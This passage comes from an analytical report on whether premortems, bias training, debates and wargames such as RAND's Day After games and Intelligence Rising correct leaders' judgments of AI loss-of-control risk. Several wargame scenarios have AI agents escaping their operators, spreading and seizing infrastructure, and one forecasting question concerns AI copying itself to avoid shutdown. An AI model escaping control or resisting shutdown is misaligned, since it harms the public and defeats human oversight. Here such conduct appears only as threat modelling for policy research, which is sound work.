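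A fall in confidence after a premortem shows that the exercise was persuasive, but not that it made people's estimates more accurate. Suppose planners give two plans an 80% chance of success each, when the true figures are 90% and 50%. A premortem lowers both estimates to 60%. The error falls from 30 points to 10 for the weak plan but rises from 10 to 30 for the strong one, so the average error is still 20 points. The exercise has made the planners more cautious without making them better at telling a strong plan from a weak one. To count as debiasing, it would have to lower confidence more in the weak plan than in the strong one.

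An organiser could also steer the result by choosing which failure to present. A team told that its country has lost control of its AI will think of reasons to slow down, whereas a team told that China has won will think of reasons to speed up. Running both versions, with different people or in a random order, would show how much the answers depend on that choice.

A *key assumptions check* is less likely to steer people, because it does not tell them which conclusion to attack. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that used one to test a widely held judgment. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind it. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted what they did not know, asked what would follow if the assumption were false, and considered whether it had once been true but no longer was. They also said how confident they were in it and how much the conclusion depended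 on it.

In the worked example from the opening section, pacing was slightly better than racing. If pacing left the chance of losing control at 6% instead of 4%, or the rival's chance of getting there first at 35% instead of 30%, the two options would be equally bad. A check would show the leader that the decision depends on a difference of 2 percentage points in one estimate or 5 in the other, and so where better evidence would be useful. It would also show a leader who favours racing which figure their case relies on.

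Carrying out the check may not help officials estimate those figures more accurately. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether individual techniques prevent the errors they are meant to prevent.

### The case for using them anyway

Artner and colleagues also examined 63 papers by American intelligence agencies, most of them from 2013 and 2014. They counted 18 that visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. These papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from conclusions somewhat better. The others tended to predict a single outcome in which current trends continued.

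RAND calls these results preliminary. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique and did not check whether the forecasts came true. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for projects where they had more time or a more open question, which could explain the difference in quality. Considering a wider range of outcomes would still be valuable when judging AI risk, because loss of control would be a sharp break with current trends, and a paper that only extends those trends will leave it out.

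But considering more outcomes does not make people better at judging how likely each one is. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That answers the criticism of the analysts, but a president who reads three vivid scenarios will probably still form some idea of how likely they are.

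Defenders also value the techniques because they make reasoning visible. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that they force analysts to spell out their reasoning, challenge their assumptions and examine alternatives systematically. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a copy of Heuer's chapter, recommends the technique for controversial subjects when analysts want to leave an "audit trail". In the case of the escaped agent, a written matrix would let an outsider find the disputed ratings.

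The trial with the tribes casts some doubt on this defence. Only 16 of the 25 analysts who used the technique reached a conclusion that matched their own matrix. An auditor reading the other nine analysts' work would have found a careful record that did not explain the conclusion. In the group without the technique, the researchers could check the working of 16 analysts, and all 16 reached the conclusion their working supported. Dhami and colleagues cite earlier warnings, including one from Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, that structured techniques could make analysts less consistent.

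The argument about teamwork is harder to assess, because most of the trials tested people working alone. Techniques may help colleagues to find out exactly where they disagree, and to argue about specific entries in a table instead of about each other. In the one small study of groups that Dhami and colleagues describe, nine teams of three students used a shared version of the analysis of competing hypotheses. All nine showed confirmation bias, which was stronger in teams whose members had started with similar beliefs. No team worked without the technique, so the study cannot show whether it helped, but it suggests that the choice of team members matters. Organisers also face that choice in the *Team A/Team B* format, named after a 1976 American exercise on Soviet forces, in which two groups develop opposing assessments.

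Many analysts told RAND that the techniques take too long, especially for papers with short deadlines. A language model could list hypotheses or fill in a matrix within seconds. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared working intelligence analysts who had such help with a control group. Speed would not remove the technique's other faults, since the model would still need a rule for telling −1 from −2 and a way to account for base rates. If the question were whether an AI system had acted on its own, investigators would also have to consider whether a related model could give an impartial answer.

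### Training people to avoid bias

Bias training aims to change how people think before a problem arises, so that they don't have to follow a procedure each time. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Morewedge and colleagues tested a video game designed to reduce confirmation bias. The game measured how much players looked for evidence that would confirm their ideas, explained the bias with examples, and gave them practice with personal feedback. A single session reduced the bias immediately, and the effect lasted at least two months.

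The effect lasted two months, which is impressive for one session but short compared with a term in office. The game also taught people to test their beliefs more fairly, which is a different skill from comparing two dangers. It might help a leader who reads only reports that the rival is ahead, but it would do less for one who reads everything and still feels that defeat by an enemy is more real than an accident at home. Nobody has shown that reducing confirmation bias also makes leaders discount the risk from their own programmes less.

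Training in forecasting has the best evidence of improving accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people estimated the probabilities of international events. Some took a training module of less than an hour, designed to reduce bias. The researchers gave everyone a Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens is off by 0.3, which squares to 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

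The trained group's scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's. The forecaster who said 70% would have improved by that much by saying between 71% and 72% instead. The gain is small for any single forecast, but over hundreds it could be worth having, given how little the training costs. Practice and general cognitive ability also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training. American intelligence analysts have gained more from pooling their forecasts. Their forecasts on a classified prediction market, where they could see the group's combined estimate, were substantially more accurate than those the agencies produced in the usual way for the same questions.

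The tournaments asked whether events would happen soon, so that researchers could score the forecasters. The gains may not extend to judgements about losing control of AI, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk.

Training can also replace one bias with its opposite. Critics of the intelligence services' courses argue that repeated warnings against overconfidence may teach people to give more timid answers. A study of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found that they were already underconfident. For example, events they gave a 70% chance happened more often than that. Such analysts' forecasts would get worse if they followed a warning against overconfidence. A course that only taught officials to worry more about their own country's AI would carry the same risk of overcorrection.

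A course could avoid this by scoring officials on both sides of the comparison. They might forecast whether tests at home will find a model evading its monitoring within six months, and whether a rival's best model will match their own by the same date. The scores would show if someone repeatedly predicted too few failures at home and too many successes abroad, a pattern close to the discount. Officials who made the opposite mistakes would learn to worry less about the home programme.

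## Measured changes in belief after scenarios, debates and role-play

Researchers can test whether an event changes people's estimates by asking for them before and after it. An hour-long event at Harvard about AI changed newcomers' estimates a lot, while months of argument barely changed those of people who already knew the subject. Neither result shows whether people changed their estimates by the right amount, since people can change their minds by mistake or fail to learn.

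### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and another 13 answering the audience's. Kestin and Soares themselves wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports how the audience's estimates changed.

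The survey asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after answers for 89 of them. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

Those medians make the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, which the researchers coded by their midpoints, so a median that crosses from the 40–60% range into the next one jumps by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. How far they moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

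| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had started with similar estimates. By the end of the evening, those who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than those who knew more. If the experts were the better judges, the event moved newcomers away from the best-informed opinion. But there were only ten experts, and only two changed their answers. The other eight may have kept theirs because they had already taken the arguments into account.

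The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. The Harvard audience started at ten times that, so its reaction is weak evidence of how a minister who regards the subject as science fiction would respond. The measured rise of 6.4 points also covers only people who stayed to answer the later survey. Another 40 completed only the first. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points.

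There was no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic crowd or of wanting to give the expected answer, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge as a possibility. They report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. This ratio compares the split among the 35 people whose answers changed with what a fair coin would produce, so it is strong evidence against random changes but doesn't show what caused the shift.

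There was also no follow-up. People gave their second answers the same evening, but a leader's revised estimate would have to last until the next decision about the programme.

People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign of genuine belief updating. But a persuasive talk that was wrong would have the same effect. After an hour on a question that divides specialists, confidence rose most among people with little earlier exposure, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Repeating the evening with an equally able sceptic would be a better test. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by as much as they had raised them, they were probably following the speaker.

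### Months of argument between informed people

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity comes close to that test, because it gave both sides time to persuade each other. It paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations of their forecasts and accurately predicted what others would say. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

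Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions too distant for any result to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how worried others were. Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. The discussion took place in written comments among mostly anonymous teammates, and one participant recalled that feedback took so long that he had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came.

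The institute tried to remove these obstacles in a second project. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about catastrophe from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The participants read background material, debated online and held regular one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

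Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked both groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. It is unclear which way the sceptics moved, because their median rose but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

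The five-point fall among the concerned came largely from the news rather than the debate, judging by the reasons they gave. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. If the study had recorded only the two medians, readers could have credited the project with the change. The Harvard survey gave its two questionnaires an hour apart, so outside events were less likely to affect the answers, but it did not ask people why they had changed them.

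Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Each side could list the other's main arguments in terms close to the ones its opponents used. They also agreed about more than their headline figures suggest:

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
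| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the concerned group both expected very capable AI this century and thought it might eventually go badly wrong. They disagreed about how soon this might happen and whether people would have time to respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a cleverer species, reached their continents. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Because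 the two groups differed in how they judged evidence, a briefing that adds more of the same evidence is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

Two groups that still differed by a factor of 170 after sharing their evidence for two months cannot both have been well calibrated, so the debate left a large error uncorrected in at least one of them. Later results don't show which. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with the scores that language models later reached on three tests. Domain experts had given those scores probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. The superforecasters would have been more accurate about the speed of progress if they had moved towards the experts' view. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters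 performed about equally over all 38 questions with known answers. The two groups hardly disagree about lesser harms. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

The 22 participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, whom theoretical arguments had not persuaded, and its absence would reassure the concerned participants. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, averaged over both possible results,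 narrow the gap between a typical pair of sceptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

Part of the reason is that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it above 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. An official at 0.1% who expects a wargame to raise that figure above 1% should have a higher estimate before the game begins.

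Debate between opponents sometimes changes minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run experiments together that showed when each theory held. The AI forecasters could not run an experiment on the end of the world, so they had only arguments and indirect evidence to exchange.

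People who disagree on an estimate can still agree on a recommendation. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance. An adviser with that view could reach the same rung of the outcome ladder as a concerned colleague without sharing the colleague's estimate.

The way a question is asked can affect people's estimates more than any of these debates. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. A reader who commented on the announcement put the difference at a factor of a million. An employee of the institute replied that its size had surprised the researchers, and that he thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges, only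 one of them below 5%, so a fall in someone's estimate from one in 25 to one in a thousand would not have shown up.

### Why an imagined event seems likelier

Talks and debates mostly offer reasons, but a scenario also asks people to picture an event, which can by itself change how likely they think it is. John Carroll showed this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). During the 1976 American presidential campaign, he asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Carroll got a similar result when he asked people to imagine how a college football team's season would go.

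He attributed the difference to the availability heuristic, since an event that people have just pictured comes to mind easily. Both groups had the same information about the election, so what they were told to picture must have shifted at least one group's answer for no good reason. Players in a wargame about runaway AI do the same kind of imagining, but for hours instead of minutes and with colleagues.

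Detailed scenarios can also inflate probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes experiments in which he asked specialists to work through possible futures for Canada and Japan, including several routes by which Quebec might leave Canada or stay in it. When they judged each branch separately, their probabilities added up to well over 100%, like those of the intelligence analysts who judged the four tribes. The effect was larger among flexible thinkers, who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory and in most other respects made better forecasts. They could see how each story might come true, so they gave each one some probability.

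The worked example uses invented figures to show how this can affect a comparison between two dangers. The leader who races faces a 10% chance of loss of control, a 20% chance that the rival gets there first, and a 70% chance of neither. Suppose an exercise splits loss of control into three separate routes and the leader, finding each story plausible, gives them 7%, 6% and 5%. Another exercise does the same for the rival's victory, and the leader gives its three routes 12%, 10% and 8%.

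| What the exercise splits up | Loss of control | Rival first | Neither | Total | Loss of control divided by rival first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Loss of control | 18% | 20% | 70% | 108% | 0.90 |
| The rival's victory | 10% | 30% | 70% | 110% | 0.33 |
| Both | 18% | 30% | 70% | 118% | 0.60 |

Scaling the totals back to 100% made the analysts' estimates more accurate, but it would not help here. In the second row, loss of control would fall from 18% to 16.7% and the rival's victory from 20% to 18.5%. Both figures shrink in the same proportion, so the last column would not change. The leader has learned nothing about AI or the rival, but now gives loss of control almost twice as much weight relative to the rival as before, because of which danger the organisers chose to divide.

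This is a more serious difficulty for scenarios than the faults of the Harvard survey, which a better study could fix. A control group and a follow-up a year later could show that a scenario had caused a lasting rise in people's estimates, but not that the rise was a correction, because a scenario about a harmless system might have raised estimates too. Features that organisers take pride in, such as a realistic plot and believable characters, may make the problem worse. Each added detail makes a story less probable, since more things have to happen, but often makes it easier to believe.

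### When inflating an estimate might correct it

A scenario that inflates estimates can correct leaders who underestimate the risk, but it misleads those who had it right. If the true risk is 10%, a scenario that multiplies estimates by 1.8, as in the second row of the table, moves a leader who had halved the risk from 5% to 9%, and a colleague who had it right from 10% to 18%. In a group made up of these two kinds of player, the exercise reduces the average error only if more than two-thirds had halved the risk.

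That makes the choice of players as important as the script. People who volunteer for an evening about extinction are unlikely to be ignoring the risk, and the Harvard audience's starting estimate of 50% supports this. An exercise that raises estimates of the risk may be better suited to a cabinet that has never discussed the subject. The organisers still wouldn't know how far to raise those estimates, because they don't know the true figure.

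A better defence is that leaders may already exaggerate the chance of a rival's victory, because governments write war plans and play wargames about rivals and read daily reports on their intentions. If this has had the effect Tetlock found, a leader starts with the figures in the third row of the table, where loss of control has a third of the weight of the rival's victory instead of half. An exercise about losing control then moves the leader to the last row, where both probabilities are too high but their ratio is 0.60, closer to the correct 0.50 than the original 0.33. The exercise would correct the discount on loss of control by adding a second exaggeration to balance the first. This depends on the leader having imagined the rival in far more detail than the accident, which organisers could check by asking players, before the game, to describe as many routes to each outcome as they can.

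Scenarios can also supply a danger that people had left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. When the researchers removed whole branches, people should have moved all of the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A leader whose list of threats omits their own AI programme may likewise fail to notice the gap. Some of the rise in their risk estimate after an exercise would then be a response to a real omission. The tournament's sceptics had no such gap by the end of their 80 hours, which may be one reason why the arguments changed their views so little.

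### Climate role-play

Climate change offers a better test of role-play than AI does, because some beliefs about it can be checked against known answers. In *World Climate*, players act as delegates to a United Nations summit and negotiate cuts in emissions. The organisers enter the players' pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model that calculates the resulting warming. If the pledges fall short of the target, the delegates have to negotiate again. An exercise can end in success or failure, depending on what the players pledge.

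Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 role-play sessions in eight countries. Afterwards, participants knew more about the causes and effects of climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were more inclined to learn and act. About 81% became more motivated to combat it. The gains were just as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, a group that tends to be sceptical about climate change.

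The gain in knowledge counts as debiasing in the strict sense. Oceans, plants and soils absorb only about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, so the concentration in the air keeps rising as long as emissions stay at today's level. Many people, including graduate students whom Sterman had tested earlier, believe that it will stop rising once emissions stop growing. A player who enters a pledge to hold emissions steady and sees the temperature climb anyway learns that this specific belief is false.

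A stronger intention to act was associated with gains in urgency but not with gains in knowledge, which were the part of the change that researchers could mark as correct. An AI exercise might therefore increase participants' urgency without improving their knowledge, and its organisers would see determined participants whether or not they had learned anything. The study also had no comparison group, and it recorded what people intended straight after a session, not what they did in the following months.

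*Role-play simulations for climate change adaptation education and engagement* (Rumore, Schenk and Susskind, 2016) describes the New England Climate Adaptation Project, which came closer to real decisions. More than 500 residents, officials and others from four coastal towns role-played planning disputes in which they had to agree on how a town like theirs should prepare for risks such as flooding. The researchers surveyed them before and after, and interviewed some of them again weeks later. Participants tended to become more concerned about local risks and more confident that their town could do something about them. But the interviews relied on what people remembered and chose to report. The project also had no similar towns without exercises for comparison, so it could not show that role-play had changed any town's plans.

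Concern and confidence rising together is a useful result, since a frightened official who sees no remedy may do nothing. It was easier to achieve in a town that could raise a road or move a pumping station than it would be with a president who doubts that a rival will slow down. The larger difference between climate and AI games is how outcomes are decided. C-ROADS is based on measurements of how the atmosphere has responded to past emissions, and outsiders can check its output. No comparable model can calculate whether a given amount of safety work would have kept an AI system under control, so the designers or umpires of an AI game have to decide. Players may then learn what the designers believe about AI. Before-and-after questionnaires, which published AI games have generally lacked, would record this as a change in the players' estimate of the risk.

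## What AI wargames have recorded

Few AI wargames aim to correct players' estimates of risk. Some teach people about AI, and others help officials plan for a crisis. Rich Girven writes in RAND's newsletter that the goal of its Day After AGI exercises is preparedness, and he counts 52 runs of nine scenarios within a year. RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. Organisers of such games report much of what players discussed and recommended, but little of what they believed before or after playing.

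### A game that everyone can lose

In Intelligence Rising, players decide for themselves how fast to build dangerous AI. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game so that decision-makers could test their assumptions. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that a game typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, which is a long time for a minister to set aside. An abbreviated version takes about three, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten the game had not worked well.

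Each turn, the teams choose what to research, what to release and whom to deal with. They advance towards AI powerful enough to transform society by moving along a technology tree, a chart in which each invention unlocks others. A team that deploys such a system before it is safe can cause a catastrophe in which every team loses.

That rule builds the reframing into the game, since loss of control counts as defeat for everyone. It does not seem to have made players cautious. In a study of 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report no team that delayed deploying a system over safety concerns. Teams did reach international agreements, but these were often fragile.

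The scoring may explain this as well as any misjudgment of risk does. It treats a catastrophe as no worse for a team than being beaten by a rival. In the worked example, a leader who counted loss of control as a defeat like any other still chose to race. Scoring all defeats equally leaves out the main reason a leader might have for slowing down. Organisers could deduct more points for a catastrophe, but players may not care much about points when nobody actually dies. Players who came to see advanced AI arrive may also not want to spend the game waiting for it.

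The records are also incomplete. Facilitators filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the rest of the evidence is what they remember. If one game in six normally included a delay for safety, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 17 games. So even the documented games alone suggest that such delays are probably uncommon among people who play Intelligence Rising. It is less clear whether they would be uncommon among national leaders, because the published breakdown of audiences has no category for governments, although it lists three games only as "other".

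The facilitators' impression that the game changed how people thought is harder to interpret, because they had helped to design the game, ran it and then wrote up its findings in the journal article *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). The first paper on the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), had already described it as a promising way to train people to reflect on avoidable strategic mistakes. Designers who know which mistakes they want players to recognise are likely to notice when players do so, but they may overlook a player who leaves convinced that the only way to be safe is to finish first.

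Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer to a separate evaluation of participants by Mani and colleagues. Independent questionnaires would have helped, but this evaluation does not appear to have been published.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND's Day After exercises require less of players. Between ten and 16 people play the National Security Council's principals, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise takes two hours, with no preparation, and has two turns that each begin with an expert's briefing. If the briefings take half an hour in total and 12 people play, each player has an average of seven and a half minutes to speak.

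RAND sets the scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that little else has changed. Notetakers record the judgments the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans they thought it should write in advance. This is a sensible way to prepare for a crisis, but RAND does not ask each player for a probability.

The Robot Insurgency scenario is the clearest example of what such an exercise can bring out. It begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Smith and colleagues found that players in all four runs argued about the culprit, because the best response depended on it:

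| Suspected cause | What players thought the response would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to pre-empt China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening military communications against attack, isolating data centres the attackers might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

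A week later in the scenario, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and they do not communicate. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively by then. Their three priorities were better analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed plan written beforehand. None of these concerns how fast the United States develops AI, but the players' task was to manage a disaster that had already happened, so the omission does not show that they were content to race. Organisers of some Day After exercises also ask what could have prevented the crisis, and answers to that question would be better evidence about the choice between racing and pacing.

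The discount could do harm in the first turn, when the cause is still unknown. The invented figures below assume only two possible causes and show the damage from each response.

| | China attacked | An AI system escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 10 | 60 |
| Cooperate with China | 50 | 10 |

If the evidence makes China and a runaway AI equally likely causes, cooperating with China is better than confronting it, with expected damage of 30 rather than 35. Confrontation is better only if the probability that China is responsible is above 56%. A leader who finds a hostile state easier to believe in than a runaway AI, and so puts that probability at 70%, expects damage of 25 from confrontation and 38 from cooperation, and confronts China. At the equal odds the evidence supports, that choice raises the expected damage by 5.

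An organiser could detect this error by asking players at the end of the first turn how likely they think each culprit is. The published discussion shows that players considered attribution essential, but not which culprit they suspected or how strongly. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to look back at their initial responses, and could then count how many would now advise something else. But blaming China in the first turn would not show that a player had reasoned badly, because the designers chose the answer. Smith and colleagues say they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control". A different team could have kept the first turn and made China guilty in the second.

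The mix of players also limits what the four runs show about officials. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third. The two runs are hard to compare, however, because the organisers made small changes to the scenario as they went along and the findings mostly pool all four groups.

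### When the crisis begins with a rival

In the Two Moonshots scenario, China launches a programme to build AGI within a year. In the second turn, an American company claims to have crossed the threshold first and asks the government for support. Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended both on how they weighed safety against falling behind and on whether they believed that the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Players who believed this were more willing to consider actions that might make a crisis with China less stable, and favoured measures so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

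If Katzke and Futerman are right, players who expect AGI to be decisive should also worry more about losing control of it. The organisers could check whether the two beliefs rise together if they recorded both for each player. The published summary reports how players' beliefs related to their recommendations, but not how their beliefs related to each other.

Players also questioned whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI. Doubt about the timetable can reduce the discount by giving players less reason to hurry, while doubt about the system's capability can increase it by giving them less reason to fear the system. Players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies progress faster, and some suggested giving them access to classified data. If the company's claim was true, that help would go to a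 firm whose system might soon become dangerous.

In Cyber Surprise, China has developed a system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American factories, banks and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The attacker might be China, an AI system that has escaped its operators, or somebody else. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! about RAND's six sessions in 2025, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model.

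Those recommendations are easier to defend if China is in control of LING MAO. If it isn't, sabotage could cripple the people best placed to contain the system, and whoever stole a copy would bring an uncontrolled system into their own country. Players knew they could not tell whether China was in control, and they lacked reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed. Several still described the choice as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting loss of power, and that view leaves little time to find out what happened.

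This may reflect the discount or may equally reflect good judgment. If the players thought that China was very probably responsible and that its advantage would soon become permanent, acting fast could have meant less expected harm. The newsletter's account does not give the probabilities they had in mind or the number of players who had held senior office. It mentions only that some sessions included former officials.

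In *Societal Warfare*, one of RAND's many other scenarios, China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs to stir up unrest, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) report on seven games, in which players concluded that hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. The resulting recommendations include credible safety commitments from those companies and more government insight into how they develop AI, so the scenario did not simply lead to a call for faster AI development. But because it treats concern about AI risks as a weakness that an enemy can use, a president who played it would have practised seeing worried citizens as targets of Chinese propaganda, and might be slower to ask whether they were right.

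Another RAND report combines observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games covered five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, a European energy scenario and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula, so they did not all test how people respond to losing control of AI. The game Tsunami is closer to this report's question because it follows national leaders while they develop and adopt AGI, instead of starting after an attack. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents it as a way to explore how countries might behave and how to design such games, not as a way to measure whether players' judgment improves.

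### A danger that the government paid for

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players are in a more awkward position here because their own government has publicly backed the model and funded its developer.

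To act against the company, a strategic asset, the officials therefore had to admit a failure and accept political and economic losses. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer. A leader who hears about the risks of a national programme mainly from the people who run it is in a similar position. Such a leader could underestimate the risk even without any psychological bias, because the information is one-sided and a higher estimate would be embarrassing.

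The remedy for that is better information. Players wanted the technical ability to evaluate AI independently, and suggested that governments use public funding and purchasing contracts to get more information from developers. They also wanted to agree in advance on what would count as a national crisis, after spending time in the exercise arguing about whether they were in one. Setting a threshold beforehand could counter a government's reluctance to act, because officials would choose it before they knew which company would cross it.

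FlowGPT did what criminals told it to, so the exercises concerned misuse rather than loss of control. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, meaning anybody can download and run it. The government can then no longer solve the problem by pressuring its own company. This complication is realistic, but it also suggests that restraint at home achieves little when others do not share it. To test how officials treat a danger of their own making, an organiser would need some groups to play without the competitor.

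### Members of Congress against a simulated China

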